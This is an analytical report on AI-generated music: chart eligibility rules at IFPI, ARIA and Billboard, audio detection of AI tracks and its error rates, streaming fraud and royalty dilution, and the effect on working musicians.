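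Clarkson's case, however, depends on the chart being about performance. *Billboard* has never judged the singing on Hot 100 records, and instrumentals can chart. The charts she complains about were never designed to honour performance, so her case is best read as a proposal that charts should do so from now on.

An AI recording could also have an advantage because listeners may believe a person is singing. Willie Stiggers, who runs the Black Music Action Coalition, said in a *Billboard* discussion that many people don't know they are listening to AI. If some of them would have skipped the song had they known, part of its chart position comes from their mistake. A clear label would remove that advantage without moving AI recordings to a separate chart.

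### A separate chart, exclusion or a label

A separate chart for AI recordings helps human artists only if the publisher also removes those recordings from the main chart. An AI chart already exists. The Sonic Intelligence Academy (SIQA) planned to launch its Top 100 AI Songs on 30 January 2026, according to *AI music now has its own "Billboard charts"* (Wieduwilt, 2026). Clarkson called for something similar eight months later. Entrants must disclose how they made their songs, and SIQA bans cloned voices of real public figures. Entrants may enjoy being on this chart, but it doesn't free any places on the Hot 100.

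Clarkson's proposal would therefore exclude AI songs from the main charts but give them a chart of their own. That chart would give someone like Jones a place to compete and keep a public record of which AI songs people play. ARIA's On Replay charts are a decent precedent, since a separate list for older songs doesn't imply that they are worse. But an AI chart would be a strange contest by Clarkson's own standard. Jones's song about her father's death would compete with tracks from people who upload in bulk, and Jones doesn't seem much more comparable to them than to Clarkson.

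Berry mentions a separate chart as a possible solution but thinks *Billboard* should have no misgivings about excluding AI completely. The best reason to exclude it is that chart places are scarce. Saving Country Music complains that *Billboard* treats it as an open question whether AI artists take places from humans. They plainly do, because a chart has a fixed number of places, though this matters more on a top 20 for local artists than on a download chart that few people follow.

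Excluding AI recordings from the charts deprives the public of some information. On 25 August Fawaz's record was the fourth most popular single by an Australian artist. Three days later Griffiths could no longer find it on ARIA's charts, though it still had its listeners. If AI recordings take a growing share of the audience, someone who reads only a chart of human recordings could be among the last to notice, and musicians have more reason than most to want to know. Streaming platforms will also still profit from the excluded tracks, which they have not removed, as Barnett (2026) points out in *AI generated music. Banned from the charts, but still in your playlist*.

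Murphy has said that iHeartMedia, a radio company that refuses to play AI-generated music, is "gatekeeping" by keeping Xania Monet from her fans. The word fits a radio ban better than a chart rule, because a station decides what its audience hears, while a chart mostly reports what people have already chosen. Saving Country Music replies that fans can still listen to whatever they want, which is true, but an act that loses its chart place also loses publicity.

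Excluding a song from a chart can also bring it publicity. In 2019 *Billboard* removed Lil Nas X's "Old Town Road" from its country chart because the song lacked "enough elements of today's country music". DJROBBLOG credits the backlash with helping the song become the longest-running No. 1 in the history of the Hot 100 up to then. A chart publisher that excludes a record for having too few human elements is likely to face a similar argument.

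Labelling AI recordings on a shared chart avoids most of these problems, because it keeps the count intact and tells people what they are hearing. Stiggers wants labels too, though he would prefer AI artists to stay off human charts. Stereogum noted in its article on Clarkson that *Billboard* has been moving towards labels and has not banned AI-generated music.

Labeling AI recordings may change very little. In July Fawaz updated his song's credits on Spotify to show that AI had generated the vocals and drums. The Music found that all three major pop radio networks kept playing it. The song stayed at No. 3 on that week's radio chart, and its plays increased. This was only a week or so after the news broke, and radio listeners don't read Spotify credits, so it is better evidence about radio programmers than about the public. Still, it gives little comfort to a singer who hoped that disclosure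 would win back her place. By Clarkson's reasoning, a labeled AI recording is still competing with human ones.

Excluding AI recordings from the charts also gives artists a stronger reason to lie about using AI. Flexin denied for months that he had used it, when admitting it would have risked little more than his reputation. He would have had even less reason to admit it if that had also meant losing his place on the Hot 100.

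*Billboard* could combine these remedies by labeling AI recordings on the Hot 100 and using the same data to publish a second chart that leaves them out. A singer at No. 31 with three AI recordings above her would be No. 28 on the human chart, and everyone's streams would still be counted on the Hot 100. Clarkson probably meant a separate chart for AI artists, but a human one seems better. It would satisfy her only if radio stations, labels and fans took it seriously and stopped treating the Hot 100 as the real contest.

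## Chart rules for AI recordings and how they are enforced

When Clarkson said that AI artists should not compete with people, official charts covering 29 countries already had rules that excluded most AI artists' records. IFPI, which represents record companies internationally, published the rules on 30 July 2026, two months before the podcast. They are stricter than her proposal in one respect, because they don't give the excluded records their own chart.

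### IFPI's six conditions

The wording came from the record companies. Universal, Sony, Warner and eight others had proposed nearly the same text a day earlier, as Music Business Worldwide reports. In the version that IFPI adopted, a chart must leave out a recording developed with generative AI if there is "reason to believe" that it fails any of these conditions:

1. Any generative AI service behind the recording is properly authorised and lawful.
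2. The recording is "substantially human made".
3. It raises no concerns about manipulation, such as bots that inflate the count.
4. It complies with the law, including copyright and personality rights (a person's control over their name, face and voice).
5. Its release does not break the AI service's own terms.
6. Streaming services tell listeners about the use of AI, in line with any law or industry standard on labelling.

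A record can have enough human involvement and still break the chart rules. Suppose a singer performs the lead vocal, her band plays all the instruments, and she adds two harmonies generated with Udio. Udio doesn't let users release songs outside its platform, so she would break the fifth condition, however small a part the harmonies play.

"Reason to believe" is also a fairly low standard. A chart compiler sees sales and stream counts, not what happened in the studio, so it could rarely prove that AI generated the vocals in a verse. The rule is workable because it doesn't require that proof, but this also means that a compiler could exclude a record that complies with the rule on suspicion alone.

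The condition about authorised services is the hardest to defend. Record companies decide which AI companies get a licence, and their trade body, IFPI, then tells charts to exclude songs made with services that lack one. Universal and Sony still dispute whether Suno's newest models are properly licensed. A singer with one Suno harmony on her record could therefore lose a chart place because of a dispute she has no part in. Victoria Oakley, IFPI's chief executive, says the aim is to keep out tracks from systems that are "ripping off artists and their music". That is a reasonable aim, but the rule penalises the software's user rather than the company that made it.

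| Position on 30 July 2026 | Countries |
|---|---|
| IFPI runs the chart and had applied the rules | Algeria, Argentina, Bahrain, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, Egypt, Indonesia, Iraq, Jordan, Kuwait, Lebanon, Malaysia, Mexico, Morocco, Oman, Peru, Philippines, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Africa, Thailand, Tunisia, United Arab Emirates, Uruguay, Vietnam |
| IFPI was working with national groups to apply them | Australia, Austria, Belgium, Croatia, Czechia, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Poland, Portugal, Slovakia, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland |

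Australia has since moved from the second group to the first, though its approach differs. The United States, Britain and Japan, three of the largest markets for recorded music, are in neither group.

The rules also apply only to official charts. South Korea's official chart is the Circle Chart, but MEOMURU's ballad topped the chart of Melon, a music service that can set its own rules. Similarly, in January, before IFPI had any worldwide rules, the song by the AI artist Jacub led Spotify's Swedish ranking while Sweden's official chart excluded it, according to Milmo (2026), in *Partly AI-generated folk-pop hit barred from Sweden's official charts*.

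### Australia's clause 7.9

ARIA put its rule in clause 7.9 of the Code of Practice for its charts. The rule applies from the chart dated 31 August 2026. ARIA will exclude a recording if it "reasonably considers" that the way somebody made, distributed or consumed it may break a law or undermine the charts' reputation, integrity or accuracy. The clause gives four examples:

- Somebody manipulated the streams or sales, or ARIA can't verify them.
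- The recording is not "substantially human created", which includes any recording whose whole or main creative elements came from AI.
- It does not follow AI labelling standards that the law or the industry requires.
- It does not comply with the law, including copyright.

ARIA can remove a recording that breaks the rules from past and future charts, adjust its positions, and withdraw its gold or platinum award (35,000 and 70,000 sales respectively, or the equivalent in streams). It can also ask for a No. 1 award back. On an album, only the tracks that break the rules stop counting.

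Under the Code, record suppliers must also avoid misleading conduct, and ARIA can exclude a supplier altogether for serious or repeated breaches. The threat of exclusion is probably the Code's best deterrent, because a small label that lied about one synthetic singer would risk the chart places of all its other artists.

When ARIA writes to an artist, it first explains its concern and invites evidence, such as recordings from the studio sessions. If the artist disagrees with the ruling, a committee of senior executives from ARIA's member companies has at most 48 hours to vote on the case. Members who don't respond are counted as agreeing with the recommendation sent with the papers. ARIA's board then makes the final decision by majority vote.

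Executives can't vote on a dispute their own company brought, and board members must stay out if their company is affiliated with the record. The Code doesn't stop them from voting on a rival's record, so an independent artist at No. 4 could have her case judged partly by someone with a record at No. 5. In its published answers to questions about the rule, ARIA (2026) says that independent labels and artists have representatives on the board.

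Those answers also promise a "transparent" process, but ARIA will not publish a list of the recordings it has assessed or excluded, and the Code makes disputes strictly confidential. Confidentiality protects a singer who is wrongly accused, but it also means other musicians can't learn from earlier cases how much AI is allowed.

Unlike IFPI's rule, ARIA's does not require an authorised AI service, because ARIA considers licensing between record companies and AI companies to be still developing. Clause 7.9 also does not mention the AI service's terms, so the singer with two Udio harmonies could probably chart in Australia. She would find it harder to qualify for the ARIA Awards. The 2026 entry rules require an authorised service and bar recordings in which AI is the "sole or central element", according to Music Business Worldwide's *ARIA blocks AI-generated recordings from Australia’s official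 charts*.

ARIA is stricter in other ways. IFPI's text sets no penalties. IFPI also asks only that people "substantially" made the record, while ARIA's answers describe an acceptable record as created "almost entirely by humans", with AI used in a minor way. A record that is two-thirds human might therefore meet IFPI's standard but not ARIA's.

The rule on songwriting is even less clear. Fortune (2026) quotes an ARIA statement that a track is eligible only if "humans wrote the song" and performed the lead vocal and primary instruments. Clause 7.9 contains no separate test of who wrote the words or the tune, and the published answers define an AI-assisted recording only by its performances. A singer who uses a chatbot's lyrics would be ineligible under the statement but probably eligible under the Code alone. ARIA should clarify which standard applies.

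### Three versions of one song

Suppose three people release versions of the same soul ballad. The first typed a request into an AI music generator and uploaded the result. The second recorded a live band but generated the lead vocal with AI. The third sang the lead herself with a live band and generated only the backing vocals.

| Recording | Under IFPI's conditions | Under ARIA's rule |
|---|---|---|
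| Made wholly from a prompt | Out, since nobody performed it | Out, even if a person mixed and mastered it |
| AI lead vocal, human band | Almost certainly out, though IFPI doesn't define "substantially human made" | Out, because ARIA names this case |
| AI backing vocals only | In, if the service is authorised, its terms allow release and listeners are told | In, whether or not the service is authorised, if the record meets ARIA's other conditions |

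In the middle case, the band and the synthetic singer both lose their chart place. The band can return to the chart by re-recording the song with a human singer, but ARIA treats that version as a new recording, without the chart history of the old one.

The same route is open to Josh Fawaz, whose "Like a Prayer" has AI-generated vocals and drums. ARIA told CBC News that the track does not meet the new requirements, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Luminate launches AI music identification framework*. He keeps his No. 2 position from May because the requirements apply only to charts from 31 August onward.

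His drums show that ARIA's rule can be hard to apply. ARIA disqualifies a record if AI generated a key instrumental performance, but it lists "AI drum machines" as a harmless use, along with mastering, stem separation and short background samples. Drums are surely key to a dance track. Whether they count as the output of an AI drum machine or as an AI-generated performance may depend on how much of the pattern the producer chose, and ARIA doesn't say how much is enough.

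ARIA settles one case that the July labels left open. It counts a recording as AI-assisted, and therefore eligible, when software materially changes a human performance, as a voice-to-voice tool does. Randy Travis's song "Where That Came From" fits this definition because another singer performed it before AI gave it Travis's voice. Xania Monet's songs don't, because Telisha Jones supplied words but no vocal for the software to change.

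### Billboard and Britain's Official Charts

On the day ARIA announced its rule, *Billboard* promised to identify the AI songs on its charts and in its articles. AI-generated music can still chart in the United States, where it "will simply be labeled as AI-generated", according to Stereogum's *Australia Bans AI-Generated Songs From Music Charts* (2026). That was also the position when Clarkson spoke, and it appears unchanged in December 2026.

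*Billboard* is a magazine, so IFPI can't instruct it. It could change its position fairly quickly, because Luminate, its data company, reviews the eligibility rules with it about every three months, and *Billboard* has the final say, according to Luminate's *About the Charts*. According to the same page, any promotional tactic, product category or "other scenario" that the rules don't mention is ineligible. Read literally, that could already exclude AI singers if the detailed rules, which require a login, don't mention them. But *Billboard* has ranked several AI singers, so it doesn't read the rule that way.

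The Official Charts Company, which compiles the UK charts, does not appear to have published a rule on AI recordings. Its album rules from January 2023 are meant to give "an accurate reflection of the popularity of each recording by reference to genuine transactions" (Official Charts Company, 2023). Under that wording, an AI record would qualify if its listeners were real people rather than bots. But the rules predate Suno's and Udio's public services, so they are weak evidence of how the company would treat AI recordings now.

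Clarkson's complaint therefore applies more to the United States than to most other countries with an official chart. In Australia, she would have had little to ask for except the second chart.

### The AI chart that already exists

The Sonic Intelligence Academy (SIQA) planned a weekly Top 100 of AI covers alongside its Top 100 AI Songs. The organisation says it is independent of the big labels, streaming services and AI companies. Its charts are meant to track songs across streaming, video, social media and airplay, according to AI Musicpreneur.

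Besides disclosing their tools, creators have to submit their songs themselves and credit what people contributed. The credit requirement is a good one, and no other chart described here has it. Jones could enter "How Was I Supposed to Know?" with herself as lyricist and Suno as the source of the sound, which would describe the song more accurately than any label on a streaming service does.

Much less is known about how the ranking works. AI Musicpreneur doesn't explain how SIQA weighs a video view against a stream, where the counts come from or who checks them, and it gives no audience figures. Without those details, a No. 1 on this chart means little to outsiders. The blog's enthusiastic coverage compares SIQA to *Billboard*, but *Billboard*'s influence comes from decades of use by radio stations and labels.

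An AI chart that relies on submissions will also tend to rank artists who are willing to admit they used AI, and it could easily miss the most popular AI song in the country. A rapper like Fenix Flexin probably wouldn't have entered "Rubberz" for a Top 100 of AI songs while he was denying that AI made it. ARIA relies on submissions too, but almost every artist wants to be on its charts. Clarkson's separate chart would also miss artists who hide their use of AI, unless its publisher could identify their songs without their help.

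### Tags that depend on honesty

The simplest way to find AI recordings is to ask for disclosure, and ARIA now requires a declaration about generative AI with every release. Asked how it will know, ARIA answers, "You tell us." If somebody raises a credible concern, it goes back to the rights holder.

Apple Music works similarly. Its disclosure tags, introduced in March 2026, were voluntary at first, and MacRumors' *Apple Music Rolling Out Disclosure Tags for AI-Made Songs* (2026) found no visible enforcement or cross-checking. On 20 August, Apple told its partners that it will require a tag wherever AI made a "material portion" of the content, and that listeners will see a "Made With AI" label later in the year. But Apple will still not run its own detection for these labels, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Apple Music to slap AI labels on Suno tracks*.

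Apple argues that the people who supply a recording know best how it was made. That is true, but they also have the most to lose from disclosing it. Apple has said that more than a third of the tracks it receives are "100% AI", a figure that appeared alongside IFPI's labels in July. Apple must have some way of estimating that share, and it seems unlikely that it used voluntary tags alone. It could presumably compare its estimate with a supplier's tags and ask about the differences.

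Spotify's song credits show AI use only if the artist has disclosed it through a label or distributor. Its "AI Persona" badge, announced on 11 August, marks the profiles of artists with AI-generated identities, and Spotify reviews those profiles itself. Spotify says that listeners need to trust that the artist "is who they say they are". By default, it also keeps these personas' music out of its recommendations.

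Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) explains that the badge identifies the type of artist, not how the music was made. Spotify looks for photorealistic AI identities, so Xania Monet is an obvious candidate, but Fawaz and Flexin would not qualify because they are real people. A cartoon singer with a generated voice might also go unlabeled. Of all these schemes, the badge is closest to Clarkson's literal words, because she objected to AI *artists*.

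The hits by Fawaz and Flexin suggest that self-disclosure is unreliable. Fawaz updated his record's credits only after it had become a success and the broadcaster ABC had investigated it, according to The Music Network. Flexin disclosed the use of AI in "Rubberz" only after it had been exposed by another producer and the generator's own detection tool.

### How a detector finds a generator's traces

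Detection tools look for marks that AI music software leaves in a recording when it turns its compact codes back into audio. They don't assess the lyrics or the singing.

The last stage of a generator has to produce more values than it receives, for example 32,000 a second from 8,000. A common method adds three zeros after every value and then smooths the result. If the incoming values were a steady 1, 1, 1, adding the zeros would give 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on. That pattern repeats 8,000 times a second, which makes it a tone at 8,000 hertz, near the top of a piano's overtones. The smoothing removes most of the tone but usually leaves a faint remnant.

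A detector measures how much energy the recording has at each frequency and looks for small peaks at such regular positions. Instruments and voices also produce peaks, but those move with the notes, so a peak that stays at exactly 8,000 hertz through a verse, a chorus and a key change is suspicious.

In *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), Darius Afchar and colleagues at Deezer proved that the stretching step produces regular peaks, and they found these peaks in music from Suno and Udio. A simple test for the peaks was more than 99% accurate in several experiments. The peaks' positions depend on the generator's design, not on the songs in its training data. Suno therefore couldn't get rid of the peaks by licensing better recordings, though redesigning the final stage could move them.

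Deezer's commercial tool probably uses related ideas. The company has applied for patents on two methods of finding "unique signatures" in synthetic audio, according to Wendel (2026) in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. Between January 2025 and August 2026, Deezer detected more than 42 million AI-generated tracks and removed them from its recommendations. It also plans to let users hide such tracks from search results before the end of 2026.

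*Billboard* has used Deezer's AI detection tool since 2025 to check songs on its charts. Vice reports that *Billboard* checked songs against Deezer's flags for a list of charting AI artists that year, and that some of those artists had also disclosed their AI use in their streaming profiles.

Luminate, which supplies *Billboard*'s data, announced its own system in August. It first uses streaming data and the information attached to each track to flag artists and songs that seem likely to be AI, then checks them with audio matching. This takes less effort than testing the audio of every recording, but an AI song that looks normal in the data may never reach the audio test.

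Luminate (2026) acknowledges other gaps in the system. It has not screened its whole database, so a song without a label may still be AI. It is starting with popular music from 2023 or later, which is sensible for a chart. An artist gets a "Human" tag only after individual clearance, and anyone with a wrong tag can ask for a review. By August, Luminate had identified thousands of AI-generated items but had not yet shown the labels to its customers.

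Luminate's label also covers less than the chart rules do. It means "a fully AI-created track", so it might not apply to a record by a human band with a synthetic lead singer, which ARIA would exclude. "Fully" seems to mean that AI created all of the *sound*, since Luminate illustrates the label with "How Was I Supposed to Know?", for which Jones wrote the words. *Billboard* would need a broader test if it ever wanted to apply IFPI's conditions.

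### How often detectors are wrong

One of the best published scores for detecting AI music comes from *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (2025). Afchar and two Deezer colleagues passed real songs through the kind of software that turns codes into sound, then trained a detector to tell the originals from the copies. It was right 99.8% of the time. Because both versions contained the same music, the detector couldn't rely on musical cues such as chord choices.

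The researchers warned against trusting that number too much. Their detector could fail after ordinary edits, such as changing the pitch or compressing the audio again, and on tracks made with kinds of software it wasn't trained on. Someone who wants to hide that a track was generated can make such edits in a minute, and honest producers also make them as part of their normal work.

New generators cause a similar problem, because a detector may miss their music until it is updated. Deezer says it can add almost any generator to its tool once it has examples, and that it has made progress in detecting AI music without them. Wendel's description of the tool gives no figures for this progress, and Deezer sells the technology, so the claim deserves some caution.

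Even a very small error rate produces many errors when a streaming service screens every recording. If a service checks 90,000 human recordings a day and wrongly flags 0.1% of them as AI, it mislabels 90 a day, or almost 33,000 a year. A detector with 99.8% accuracy would mislabel 180 a day if it misjudged human and AI recordings at the same rate, 0.2%.

How far one can trust a flag also depends on what share of the recordings checked are AI. Suppose a detector catches 99% of AI recordings and wrongly flags 0.1% of human ones. If it checks 90,000 of each in a day, it makes 89,100 correct flags and 90 false ones, so about one flag in a thousand is wrong. If *Billboard* runs the same detector on 1,000 charting songs, of which 10 are AI, it can expect about 10 correct flags and one false one, so roughly one flag in 11 is wrong.

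Chart compilers therefore have to be more careful with a flag than a streaming service does, and they can be, because 11 songs are few enough to check by hand. At Deezer, a wrongly flagged singer disappears from recommendations. Tidal, another streaming service, announced in June that it would stop paying royalties on tracks it identifies as fully AI-generated, so there she would lose her income from them. On the ARIA charts she could lose the biggest achievement of her career, so ARIA is right to ask for her side before it acts.

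Watermarks may make detection more reliable. The generator adds a pattern to the audio that people can't hear but software can find, so a detector doesn't have to rely on accidental traces. European Union law gave services already on the market, including Suno, until 2 December 2026 to mark their output in machine-readable form. But a watermark helps only with generators whose makers add one, and people who run a downloadable model on their own computers may be able to leave it out.

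### Why AI-assisted recordings are harder to identify

Most detectors are trained to recognise fully synthetic tracks. If a record has a human singer, a real band and eight bars of generated strings, the peaks that reveal generated audio appear only in those eight bars, and louder instruments may mask them. A detector that averages over the whole song could miss them.

SubmitHub, a service that musicians use to promote their songs, has made one of the few attempts to count mixed recordings. It ran its own detector on more than a million releases from July 2026. According to Ross (2026), in *AI detected in 40% of music released in July, study reveals*, it judged 23.2% to be fully AI-generated and found signs of AI audio that people had "modified or processed" in another 15.3%. The second figure is less reliable because processing weakens the traces of AI. It could therefore be too low, or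 it could be too high if the detector mistakes heavily processed human recordings for AI.

That mistake is quite possible because software that separates a voice from a piano, or cleans up a noisy vocal, often rebuilds the sound with methods much like a generator's. The software could leave similar marks on an entirely human performance. ARIA treats stem separation and AI mastering as harmless, so a detector that reacted to them would wrongly flag recordings that follow the rules.

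It is harder to enforce the rule when software gives one singer's performance another singer's voice. A model generates all of the vocals that listeners hear, so a good detector should flag them. But the record is still eligible under ARIA's rule because a person sang the part first, and the finished audio doesn't reliably show whether that happened.

The chart rules also depend on judgments that can't be made by measuring sound. If a detector showed that a third of a recording was synthetic, someone would still have to judge whether that third was the "primary portion of the creative elements", or whether the synthetic guitar was a key performance or decoration.

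ARIA says it will judge each recording on its own facts and expects this "to get harder before it gets easier". If a vocal is disputed, the most useful evidence is likely to be material such as the unmixed session takes, with the singer's breaths, wrong notes and second attempts. AI generators may become able to fake these too, but for now a singer who keeps them has a much better defence than one with only the finished song.

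## Whether AI is replacing human musicians

A singer who keeps her session takes can prove that she sang on a record, but somebody has to hire her first, and no chart rule can make them do it. Clarkson said that we can't lose the human element. The headline version, that AI should never replace humans, raises a wider question about listeners, money and jobs. "Replace" could mean any of these:

- **Listening time.** People play AI recordings when they would otherwise have played human ones.
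- **Royalties.** AI recordings take part of the money that streaming services pay out, which can happen even if no human listener changes their habits.
- **Paid work.** Someone generates a guitar part, a demo vocal or the music for an advertisement instead of paying musicians for it.
- **Stardom.** An AI artist gets the radio play, chart places and record contracts that a human performer would have had.

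A separate chart would mainly affect stardom. If *Billboard* had moved Xania Monet off its radio chart, a human act would have had her No. 30 spot and the publicity that came with it. That act might have gained some listeners and royalties, since people find songs through charts. But a separate chart would not help a session drummer who lost a job to an AI generator.

### How many AI recordings people upload and play

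Since January 2025, Deezer has counted the fully AI-generated recordings it receives. Most of the figures come from Music Business Worldwide, and those for early 2026 come from KBC's *Key highlights from IFPI Global Music Report 2026* (2026) and the distributor iMusician.

| Date | AI-generated tracks a day | Share of new uploads |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | about 10% |
| Early 2026 | over 60,000 | about 39% |
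| April 2026 | almost 75,000 | about 44% |
| June 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days |

Uploads grew ninefold in 17 months, but Wendel reports that Deezer still attributed only 1% to 3% of its streams to these recordings in October 2026. Bots or paid accounts produced up to 85% of the recordings' streams in 2025.

AI music's share of streams has probably risen since mid-2025, when Deezer put it at about 0.5%, with up to 70% of those streams fraudulent. If 70% were fraudulent, genuine listening to AI music made up 0.15% of all streams. At the low end of Deezer's current range, genuine listening would still be 0.15% (15% of 1%), so fraud could account for the whole increase. At the high end, genuine listening would have tripled to 0.45%.

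Uploads and streams differ so much partly because an upload counts even if nobody plays it. Generating a song costs about a cent, plus any distributor fee, while each genuine play takes a few minutes of someone's time.

New uploads are also a small part of what people can play. Paste Magazine's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* (2026) reports that Deezer identified about 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025. The article gives this as roughly 1% of the 120 million songs on the service, but it is about 11%. AI music can therefore make up half of a day's uploads and about 11% of the catalogue, and still have very few listeners.

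Deezer's refusal to recommend AI tracks lowers the figure further, and on equal terms they might get more than 1% to 3%.

Apple Music, a much bigger service, has a similar gap between uploads and listening. Fully AI-generated music makes up more than a third of what it receives, but its vice president Oliver Schusser said in April 2026 that such music is "below 0.5% of usage". The summary of TechRadar's *‘Every label in the world is delivering AI’* gives the figure as 0.5% of *users*, which is a different claim. Schusser also said that Apple had built its own software to recognise AI music and the model that made it, so the estimate needn't depend on what labels declare. In a later letter to the industry, Apple put AI music at "significantly less than 1%" of plays, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple Music shares what it is doing to ‘keep music fair’*.

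These figures include only the AI music that the companies recognise. In December 2026 the press obtained a major record label's report on unlabelled AI music. Lee (2026), in *Music streaming platforms failed to label AI-generated songs, leaked report shows*, writes that well-known AI artists such as Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue carried no label on Deezer, Tidal, Apple Music, Spotify or YouTube. Houghton (2026), in *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers*, reports that some of the unlabelled tracks had millions of plays. Deezer labels the AI music it detects, so it seems quite likely that it also left its unlabelled tracks out of its statistics, though a missing label doesn't prove that a service did so. One undetected song with five million plays would add more to the listening figures than thousands of detected tracks that nobody played.

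*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in the playlists they brought from other services. Someone with 2,000 saved songs and a single AI track counts towards that 57%, so the figure is good evidence that AI music reaches a lot of people, but not that they spend much time listening to it.

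Spotify's published numbers are less useful for this purpose because they mix AI music with other spam and count tracks rather than plays. Spotify kept more than 50 million tracks out of its recommendations over the past year and has removed more than 75 million altogether, according to McNeal (2026), in *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions*.

AI recordings probably account for less than 1% of genuine listening on Deezer and Apple Music, or somewhat more if the detectors are missing hits. By this measure, AI is not yet replacing human musicians. That may not be true in 2028, since the generators keep improving and several AI songs have already become real hits.

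### How the royalty pool divides the money

Spotify, Apple Music and several other services use a pro-rata system. As Michigan Public explains, an artist's share of the royalty payments matches their catalogue's share of all streams. In February 2026, artists' groups from several countries complained in an open letter called "Say No To Suno" that AI music "dilutes the royalty pools of legitimate artists".

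Suppose a service has $1,000,000 to pay out for a month with 100 million streams, and 2 million of those streams are of AI recordings. Each stream earns one cent, so the AI recordings earn $20,000. If the service then identifies 85% of the AI streams as fraudulent and removes them, 300,000 AI streams remain out of a total of 98.3 million. They earn 300,000 ÷ 98,300,000 × $1,000,000, or about $3,050.

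The table shows what this means for a singer with a million streams that month.

| Case | AI streams that count | Money to AI recordings | Money to the singer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI recordings on the service | 0 | $0 | $10,204 |
| The service misses all the fraud | 2,000,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| The service removes 85% of AI streams | 300,000 | about $3,050 | $10,173 |

The singer loses 2% of her income if nobody catches the bots and about 0.3% if the service does, even if her own fans play her as much as before. When somebody leaves a generated piano playlist on overnight, her million streams stay the same, but the pool is split among more plays. The artists' groups are therefore right that dilution happens, although it is small at current listening levels.

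Record companies earned $31.7 billion worldwide in 2025, nearly 70% of it from streaming, according to KBC. If AI recordings took 0.3% of streaming revenue worldwide, they would earn about $65 million a year. This estimate is rough because it applies Deezer's figures to services with different listeners and different ways of catching fraud.

Some artists could lose much more than the average. The R&B singer SZA complained to the magazine *i-D* about AI covers of songs by Olivia Dean, a British singer who had recently become famous, and said of Dean, "She can't even collect the streams." SZA is right about the recording, since the money for a cover's recording goes to whoever released it. Dean co-writes her songs, so she should still get songwriting royalties if the uploader declares the song properly. A singer who performs other people's songs would not get those royalties.

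### Why so much of the AI streaming is fraudulent

Streaming fraud is older than AI music. A fraudster uploads some songs, has bots play them and collects the royalties. A million plays of one song by an unknown act look suspicious, but a hundred plays each of 10,000 songs look much more like ordinary unpopular music, and at a cent a play they would earn the same $10,000. Some scammers now spread their plays over many tracks for this reason, according to AllHipHop's *Apple Music Raises Fraud Penalties After 2B Fake Streams*. Recording 10,000 songs used to be the expensive part of this scheme, but AI music generators make it cheap.

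In 2024 US prosecutors charged a North Carolina musician with fraud, alleging that he used bots to play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs billions of times and collected more than $10 million in royalties. Songs used this way need no audience, which helps explain why people upload so much music that nobody listens to.

Still, AI recordings may not receive most of the fake plays. Before 2025, Deezer found that 7% of all plays on its service were fraudulent, according to Radio X. If AI recordings get 2% of plays and 85% of those are fake, their fake plays make up 1.7% of all plays, about a quarter of the older 7% figure. The rest would have gone to recordings by people, or at least to recordings that Deezer hadn't identified as AI.

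Other services report much less fraud. Spotify put it at under 1% in the same period and Apple at 0.3%, while Apple's *Measuring Impact* now says "well below 1%". The companies may define fraud differently, and some have free accounts, which are cheaper for bot operators. Deezer's 85% may therefore not apply to Apple or Spotify.

Apple fines the people responsible for fake plays. According to the distributor RouteNote, it doubled its penalties to between 10% and 50% of the royalties linked to those plays and returns the money to the common pool. Schusser says fraudulent uploads fell by 60% after Apple introduced the penalties. But when a service mistakes a bot for a listener, it pays the fraudster and overstates how many people like AI music.

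### Session players, background music and stars

Streaming figures can't show whether musicians are losing paid work. A company that uses AI to generate music for a training video never uploads it to Deezer, and no statistic records the composer it would otherwise have hired.

The musicians most at risk are probably those whose customers don't care who performs the music. People who buy tickets to see Clarkson want Clarkson, and wouldn't accept a cheaper copy of her voice, even a perfect one. But a shop that needs cheerful guitar music for an advertisement wants it quickly and cheaply. Many session singers and players supply customers like this, as do music libraries, which sell ready-made tracks for videos and advertisements.

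In the Moises survey of musicians, about 27% of all respondents had generated a backing track with AI. Songwriters now use AI generators to arrange and perform their demos, work that used to go to demo singers and players. One LANDR user generated vocals instead of finding a singer.

But we can't count each of these as a lost job. An amateur who generates a bass line to practise with was never going to hire a bassist, and the LANDR user might have asked a friend or given up. Researchers would have to ask users whether they would otherwise have paid someone, and how much. Better evidence would come from asking session musicians how many bookings they had before and after generators became good.

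Employment statistics would miss much of AI's effect on musicians, because many are self-employed and combine several kinds of work. A session singer who gets two bookings a month instead of five is still a working musician, and she may make up the difference by teaching. If her income falls, the cause could be AI, but it could also be cheaper home studios or a quiet year for advertising. Researchers could try to separate these causes by comparing demand for recording sessions with demand for work that an AI generator can't do, such as playing at weddings.

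Some individual records are easier to judge. A producer who wants a new version of an old song would normally pay somebody to sing it, but no singer earned a session fee from Josh Fawaz's "Like a Prayer". Two producers worked on MEOMURU's ballad, but no singer or arranger did. These two hits show that generated performances are good enough to take paid work from musicians, but not how often that happens.

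Few AI artists have become stars so far. Xania Monet's record contract with Hallwood Media is the best example of an AI artist getting something that human performers compete for. The money still went to a human, because Telisha Jones, a poet who uses an AI generator, signed the contract. That makes little difference to a singer who might otherwise have got the contract and shared the income with a band and a producer.

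### CISAC's forecast of lost income

The best-known prediction about musicians' income comes from CISAC, the international confederation of royalty societies, whose members represent songwriters and composers. In December 2024 it published a study by the consultancy PMP Strategy, which forecast that nearly 25% of music creators' revenues would be at risk by 2028, or as much as €4 billion in that year, according to Wendel. Press reports often replace "at risk" with "lost", but some of that money may never be lost.

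The forecast was that AI music would take about 20% of streaming revenue and about 60% of music libraries' revenue by 2028. The streaming figure looks much too high at the moment. AI music's genuine share of listening on Deezer is around 0.3%, which would have to grow more than sixtyfold in two years to reach 20%, and Apple's 0.5% would have to grow fortyfold. Uploads have grown quickly enough to make such a rise imaginable, but listening hasn't kept pace, and most of the big services now keep at least some AI music out of their recommendations.

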